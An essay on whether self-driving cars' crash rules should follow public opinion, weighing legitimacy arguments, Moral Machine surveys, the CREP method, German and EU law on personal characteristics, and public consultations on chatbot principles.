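When people know the facts, have thought about them and still disagree, whoever writes a self-driving car's rules imposes one group's view on another. Some writers argue that the public should therefore decide, even though it may be wrong. Others want to follow public opinion only because unpopular rules would discourage people from using a safer kind of car.

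### Why the people at risk should have a say

Suppose a manufacturer programs its cars to protect children at the expense of adults. A woman of 60 who has never ridden in one crosses the road in front of them every day. She never agreed to the risk, and she thinks her life should count for as much as anyone's. The manufacturer may have thought harder about the question than she has, and it may be right. She can still ask why its opinion should bind her when hers doesn't bind the manufacturer. Telling her the rule is correct won't help, because she disputes that. If she had an equal say in making the rule, she has a reason to accept it even while she thinks it mistaken.

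This argument applies when a risk falls on people who haven't consented to it, informed and fair-minded people disagree about it, and everyone needs the same rule. It doesn't support a majority that wants cars to hit members of an ethnic minority, because fair-minded people agree that this is wrong.

Letting each owner choose a setting may not avoid the problem. Savulescu and colleagues expect that owners would choose to save people like themselves, or their own families, and that everyone would end up worse off than under a common rule. The woman on the crossing would also have no say in the choice.

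Savulescu and colleagues argue that in a liberal democracy, a policy's legitimacy (the government's right to make it binding on people who disagree) depends on whether the public has a role in shaping it. An unpopular law can meet that condition if elected representatives passed it. They add that when a government is choosing between policies, matching public preferences counts in a policy's favour, though other reasons may outweigh it.

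A survey can show that a rule agrees with public preferences, but it doesn't give the public a role in making the rule. A citizen who could vote in the election that led to a rule had a role in making it, even if she hates the result. She has no such role when a company's model merely happens to match what she would have said.

Some writers cited by Paulo and colleagues want a political solution to crash dilemmas instead of a moral one, because people's moral preferences are diverse and likely to remain so. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair want both moral theory and public opinion to count. In their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, they call for a "broad public debate" in which philosophers would draft principles, explain what they imply and criticise them. In *Enter Technico*, a review article on the book, Hölzer (2025) welcomes the proposal but complains that the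 discussion lacks an engineer.

### Whether an unpopular rule would cost lives

The practical case treats public opinion as a fact to plan around, not as an authority. If people dislike the rules for self-driving cars, they will keep their old cars, and more of them will die. On this argument, the opinion of a rich man who might buy a self-driving car matters more than that of a poor woman who never will, whereas the political case gives them an equal say. The practical case also gives no weight to a preference once people have got used to the cars.

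In a footnote, Savulescu and colleagues predict that if governments required self-driving cars to always sacrifice their occupants, people would almost certainly use these cars far less, and everyone would be more likely to die on the road. They also say that governments can offer incentives to people reluctant to buy more ethical cars, or even coerce them. If that works, an unpopular rule need not delay adoption much.

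The number of deaths a delay causes depends on what people would drive in the meantime. In the earlier invented example, self-driving cars killed 20 people a year, and a year's delay caused 80 extra deaths. Hölzer cites road-safety researchers who think that a driver supported by technology could, under certain conditions, be at least as safe as a fully automated car. If drivers with such support killed 25 people a year, a year's delay would cause five extra deaths, and a rule that saved two lives a year would make up for them in two and a half years instead of 40.

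Paulo and Kirchmair cite a study that found driver error, impairment, fatigue or distraction in almost 90 per cent of crashes. This leaves much room for improvement, but a machine may make mistakes of its own. A car's good record in one city also doesn't show that it would do well elsewhere. Hölzer calls the assumption that it would the "ODD fallacy", after the operational design domain (the roads, speeds and weather for which engineers designed the system).

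The practical case also assumes that crash rules affect what people buy, and the evidence for this comes from surveys. In a 2015 survey, participants were much less likely to consider buying a self-driving car if the government required it to minimise casualties. But the survey had asked them to think about a car that might kill them. Real buyers also think about price and parking, and may never ask about the crash rule. The participants' answers are therefore good evidence that people dislike the idea of being sacrificed, but poor evidence of what they would buy.

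Those surveys were also about passengers, so they don't show that anyone would refuse to buy a car because it ignored pedestrians' ages. The Moral Machine's designers expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child, and they may be right, but this is a prediction. The practical case therefore has some support as a reason not to require cars that sacrifice their passengers, but very little as a reason to copy the other preferences recorded by the Moral Machine.

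The philosopher Hubert Etienne rejects the life-saving argument altogether. *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Rigley, 2022) summarises his reasons: the money spent on developing the cars could relieve starvation, and the cars would save different people instead of simply saving more, since they would kill some who would otherwise have lived. Neither reason is convincing. The first applies to almost any spending on cars, and many safety measures change who dies as well as how many. If deaths fall from 100 to 20, the families of the 20 may have a complaint, but it is hard to see why it should outweigh the 80 fewer deaths.

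### A survey answer is not a vote

Etienne criticises the Moral Machine more strongly. According to Rigley, he objects that visitors gave first reactions without reasoning about what was right. In his words, "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". He adds that people don't settle such dilemmas by voting, because they reason, debate and have a right to their own opinions. In the abstract of his talk *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, Etienne calls theories of computational social choice, which underlie proposals to automate voting on dilemmas, a great danger for democracies.

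The lack of debate is a serious problem for anyone who treats the answers as knowledge. It matters less for the political case, since a vote counts even if the voter has not read about the issue or discussed it. Democracies also settle some matters of life and death by voting, usually through representatives who set speed limits or health budgets.

An important difference between a vote and a survey is that voters know their decision will bind people. Someone who judged 13 crash scenarios on the Moral Machine website in 2016 had little reason to expect that a car might one day act on their answers. If they had known, they might have taken more care or refused to take part. Researchers could tell respondents in advance that their answers may be used this way, but that would also give them a reason to exaggerate.

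Voters can also remove a government that decides badly. If a car acts on survey answers and kills a child, the parents can't vote the respondents out, ask for their reasons or find out who they were. Etienne argues that because a car is not a moral agent, the chain of responsibility breaks when it makes ethical decisions. The law could prevent this by holding a manufacturer or regulator responsible for choosing to use the data, but then the decision would be theirs and the survey only something they consulted.

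A manufacturer would also find it hard to defend itself with a survey in a British court. The standard in negligence cases is what a reasonable person would have done, and lawyers traditionally imagine this person as a passenger on the Clapham omnibus. In 2014, in *Healthcare at Home v Common Services Agency*, the UK Supreme Court explained that calling real passengers as witnesses would be a mistake, because the reasonable person is a legal standard for the court to apply. A court would presumably reject the Moral Machine's percentages for the same reason.

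Futurium, a Berlin museum, quotes another critic, Armin Grunwald, who served on the German ethics commission. He warns that surveys show what people think about an ethical question, but that doesn't make their view right. This is a good objection to inferring what is right from what is popular, but supporters of the political case already accept it. They say that a fair decision can bind people even if it is mistaken.

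Iyad Rahwan, one of the Moral Machine's designers, agrees with Grunwald that a survey can't resolve ethical questions. He wants policymakers to know how ordinary people feel because policymakers may have to justify their decisions to a public that disagrees. Used this way, the survey data serve only as a warning of possible public disagreement.

The ethics commission was not a democratic body either. Germany's transport ministry appointed experts in philosophy, theology, law and technology to it, according to a Bundestag paper. Jean-François Bonnefon, who worked with Rahwan on the Moral Machine, sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists, but Paulo and colleagues quote him regretting that citizens could not voice their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

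### What a majority may not choose

Paulo and colleagues note that in a constitutional democracy, a majority can turn almost any preference into law, but not one that violates fundamental rights. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the law must protect everyone's right to life. Article 14 bars discrimination in the enjoyment of that right on grounds such as sex, race, birth "or other status". Suppose a country required self-driving cars to hit the older of two people whenever they couldn't avoid hitting one. An old man there would have less protection every time he crossed the road, because of something he can't change. Critics of the Moral Machine conclude that no majority could authorise such a rule.

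The argument is very strong against distinctions by race, sex or social status, but less clear for age. People who reach old age were once young, so a rule that favours the young could give them all the same protection over a lifetime, except those who were already old when the rule began.

Rights also don't settle what a car should do once it ignores personal characteristics, because the right to life can support a swerve as well as forbid one. Paulo and colleagues point out that, according to the European Court of Human Rights, states have a duty to protect people from avoidable dangers. They suggest that this duty might require a state to let a car sacrifice one person to save another if both would otherwise die.

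Under rule 9 of the 2017 code from Germany's ethics commission, "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" is "strictly prohibited" in an unavoidable accident. The rule also bars offsetting victims against one another, although it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

The commission's code was only advice, but in 2021 Germany passed a law on autonomous driving. Hölzer explains that the law requires a car's accident-avoidance system to be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If human lives are at stake on both sides, there must be "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

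This wording is broader than rule 9, which doesn't list social status. But it doesn't settle whether five lives count for more than one, because the number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic. Paulo and colleagues describe Germany's regulation of moral dilemmas as still ambiguous.

Kirchmair notes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the European Union followed in August 2022 with Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. It too prohibits weighting by personal characteristics when a fully automated vehicle can't avoid endangering one life or another.

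If public opinion has the authority of a statute, a statute has a better claim to that authority than a survey does. When Germany's parliament passed the 2021 law, elected representatives rejected a preference for sparing the young that Moral Machine visitors around the world had expressed. Voters who object can elect a different parliament, which can change the law. The latest amendment in the official text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), dates from 12 May 2026.

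Parliament's freedom also has limits. One expert quoted in Science Media Center Germany's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?* points out that the German constitution rules out discriminatory legislation.

Some of the technical rules leave even less room for a dilemma. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and drive it under limited conditions, with a human ready to take over. Hölzer explains that such a car may swerve to avoid a collision only if three conditions hold:

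- Swerving is at least as safe as braking, both for the occupants and for other road users.
- It doesn't cause a collision with anyone in the car's new path.
- It doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

If five people stand in front of such a car and one stands beside them, it may not swerve into the one.

Hölzer argues that braking should be the default for self-driving cars. The car can't predict how other people will react to a swerve, and if it leaves the road it may roll over or hit something its sensors missed. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it is also a moral choice, because braking will sometimes let more people die than swerving would. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz but writes in a private capacity. The company would find a simple braking rule easier to implement.

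### How Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice works

Courts and parliaments exclude some rules and leave many others open. Savulescu and colleagues propose Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP), a method for using public opinion to choose among the rules left open. A person usually seeks reflective equilibrium alone, but in CREP, policymakers and their advisers compare the public's judgements with several moral theories and look for a policy that fits both.

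The process starts with evidence about what people think, from large surveys, focus groups and citizens' juries (small groups of citizens who study a question together). Academic research and statements by expert bodies can also be used at this stage.

The deliberators then screen the answers, a step Savulescu and colleagues call "laundering". They exclude answers that depend on a passing mood, the order of the questions or irrelevant changes in wording. They check that respondents understood the question and had time to think, and that the sample represents the whole population. They also give more weight to what people do than to what they say. Fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women in one survey said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90 per cent of women who receive the diagnosis do so.

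That example also shows how hard the correction is. Women who would continue the pregnancy anyway may be less likely to have the diagnostic test, so part of the gap may reflect who gets a diagnosis. Savulescu and colleagues suggest using small experiments with animals or virtual reality to correct large surveys about trolley cases. But those experiments do not consistently show that people are readier to act than they say, so nobody knows how large the correction for cars should be.

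The deliberators next compare the remaining preferences with moral theories, intermediate principles and professional guidelines. Using principles that the population already holds would favour legitimacy, while using theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism would favour moral justification. Savulescu and colleagues prefer the philosophers' theories but want a balance, because a theory unrelated to public views would reduce legitimacy.

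A preference gains support from each theory it fits, partly because more people can then accept the policy for their own reasons. If a preference conflicts with all or most reasonable theories, the deliberators dismiss it, however popular it is. If the theories conflict with one another, public opinion has more influence, and the deliberators can weight each theory by how well it reflects the public's views.

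Where feasible, citizens' juries discuss the question first, and their conclusions go to a smaller group of policymakers and experts. Members of this group are supposed to act as representatives and set aside their own intuitions. Their policy then enters the ordinary democratic process. Once the cars are on the road, auditors should check whether the cars' behaviour makes ethical sense.

### Sex, age and the number of victims

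Savulescu and colleagues apply the method to the Moral Machine using three theories. They take the first, a strict Kantian view based on equal human dignity, from the German commission. The other two are utilitarianism and a simplified contractualism, which asks what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance.

| | Sex | Age | Number of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choices | Slightly favour women | Strongly favour the young | Strongly favour saving more |
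| Kantian view | Ignore | Ignore | Do not trade lives |
| Utilitarianism | Ignore | Favour the young | Save more |
| Contractualism | Ignore | Probably favour the young if the gap is large | Save more |
| Outcome | Ignore | Undecided | Save more |

Sex is the easy case because the three theories agree that a car should ignore it. The deliberators would therefore dismiss a preference for saving women even if 90 per cent of the public held it. A government could then learn from public opinion only that it would have to explain its policy. In practice it would have little to explain, because most people also want cars to ignore sex when they have that option.

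Age is a harder case. A utilitarian would save the young because they have more life ahead of them. A contractualist would probably agree if the choice were between a 10-year-old and an 80-year-old. For smaller gaps, Savulescu and colleagues cite a study in which participants chose which of two infants should receive intensive care. Participants favoured an infant who would live much longer, but preferred to toss a coin when one would live to about 40 and the other to 41. Savulescu and colleagues infer that a car might favour a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but treat a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old alike, though they leave the question open for further research and debate.

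Paulo and Kirchmair use the same method and reach a firmer conclusion. They rely on Bigman and Gray's study, in which most participants wanted cars to treat all ages equally. Since the theories also disagree, they use human rights as a tie-breaker. Most jurisdictions ban age discrimination, so they conclude that a car should ignore age.

Public opinion on age is therefore advisory, and the advice depends on which survey the deliberators use. Savulescu and colleagues accepted the Moral Machine's data, but they should have been more cautious about the results on age because the survey did not let respondents choose equal treatment.

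Hölzer's engineering objections apply to both conclusions. Current cars can't reliably detect a person's age, sex or social status, and can't always count how many people are in front of them. Even a car with no rule about age may treat children worse, because small people are harder for sensors to detect. To reduce that disadvantage, developers have to take age into account during training by labelling children in the data and possibly giving those examples extra weight.

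The public and two of the theories agree about the number of victims. The Kantian view in the table is stricter than the German code, since rule 9 of the code allows general programming to reduce injuries. But the public's view on numbers is less certain than it looks. Paulo and colleagues report that in Bigman and Gray's second study, 81.6 per cent preferred to save more lives and 17.9 per cent preferred equal treatment. Hölzer checked the supplementary material and concluded that the two figures had been swapped.

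Hölzer is probably right, because Paulo and colleagues themselves say that participants largely preferred equal treatment for every feature except lawfulness. In the first study, 60 per cent chose to save more lives even when given an equality option, so the preference for saving more lives is real. But deliberators who relied on the 81.6 per cent figure would overestimate how firm that preference is.

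### Who does the weighing

Savulescu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method is circular, because deliberators need moral views to decide which public preferences are biased. They reply that some biases show up as inconsistency, as when people judge the same case differently after it is reworded, and that deliberators can identify others using moral claims nobody seriously contests, such as that skin colour is irrelevant. Uncontested claims work for race, but they won't settle whether a preference for the young is a prejudice or rests on a good reason, which is the question the method was supposed to answer.

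The result also depends on which theories the deliberators count. Of the three in the table, two favour the young in at least some cases and one doesn't. Adding a strict egalitarian theory, which gives everyone an equal chance, would make the count two against two. Hölzer suspects that human rights may add no independent reason when a moral theory already forbids discrimination, so using them as a tie-breaker could count the same reason twice. Human rights may also exclude some policies without identifying the best of those that remain.

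Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready way to handle a widespread preference that some theories support and others reject, and that legitimacy and moral justification may point to different policies. A regulator most needs help in these cases. The method can still require her to explain which answers she excluded and which theories she relied on. Her explanation would give people more to challenge than a survey result alone.

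### Public values within fixed limits

Sütfeld and colleagues' later proposal lets higher-level rules override the fitted numbers, and it gives public data more power over a narrower question. German law leaves some room for this. It gives human life the highest priority, but the provisions that Hölzer describes don't specify how much damage to a parked van a car should accept to save a dog. If the public's answers supplied that number, they would determine how much damage the car accepts unless somebody overrode them.

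Using public answers is easier to defend here than in choosing between a child and an adult, because a mistaken value for a van does less damage and reasonable people can disagree about it. But people can override only the mistakes they notice. Those who write the rules and check the numbers still have the final authority, and they should be accountable for the numbers they leave alone as well as those they change.

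Companies have also asked the public which principles language models should follow. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project consulted roughly 1,000 American adults. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Anthropic removed unsuitable statements, combined similar ones and trained an experimental model on those with broad support. About half of the ideas overlapped with the company's own principles. The model performed about as well on language and mathematics as one trained on the company's principles, and showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories. Participants' votes largely determined the experimental model's principles, but did not oblige Anthropic to use them in its products.

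OpenAI published the results of a newer consultation in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from different countries compared possible chatbot answers, and the company checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI treated their preferences as advice, adopting some changes and declining others.

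In both projects, people mainly gave their views individually rather than debating them, so neither would satisfy Etienne. But participants knew they were being asked how a machine should behave, which makes their answers more like votes than answers to the Moral Machine are. The choices were also less stark, since a chatbot can respond to a contested moral question by explaining several views. Participants who disliked the company's final decision could stop using its chatbot but could not replace the decision-makers.
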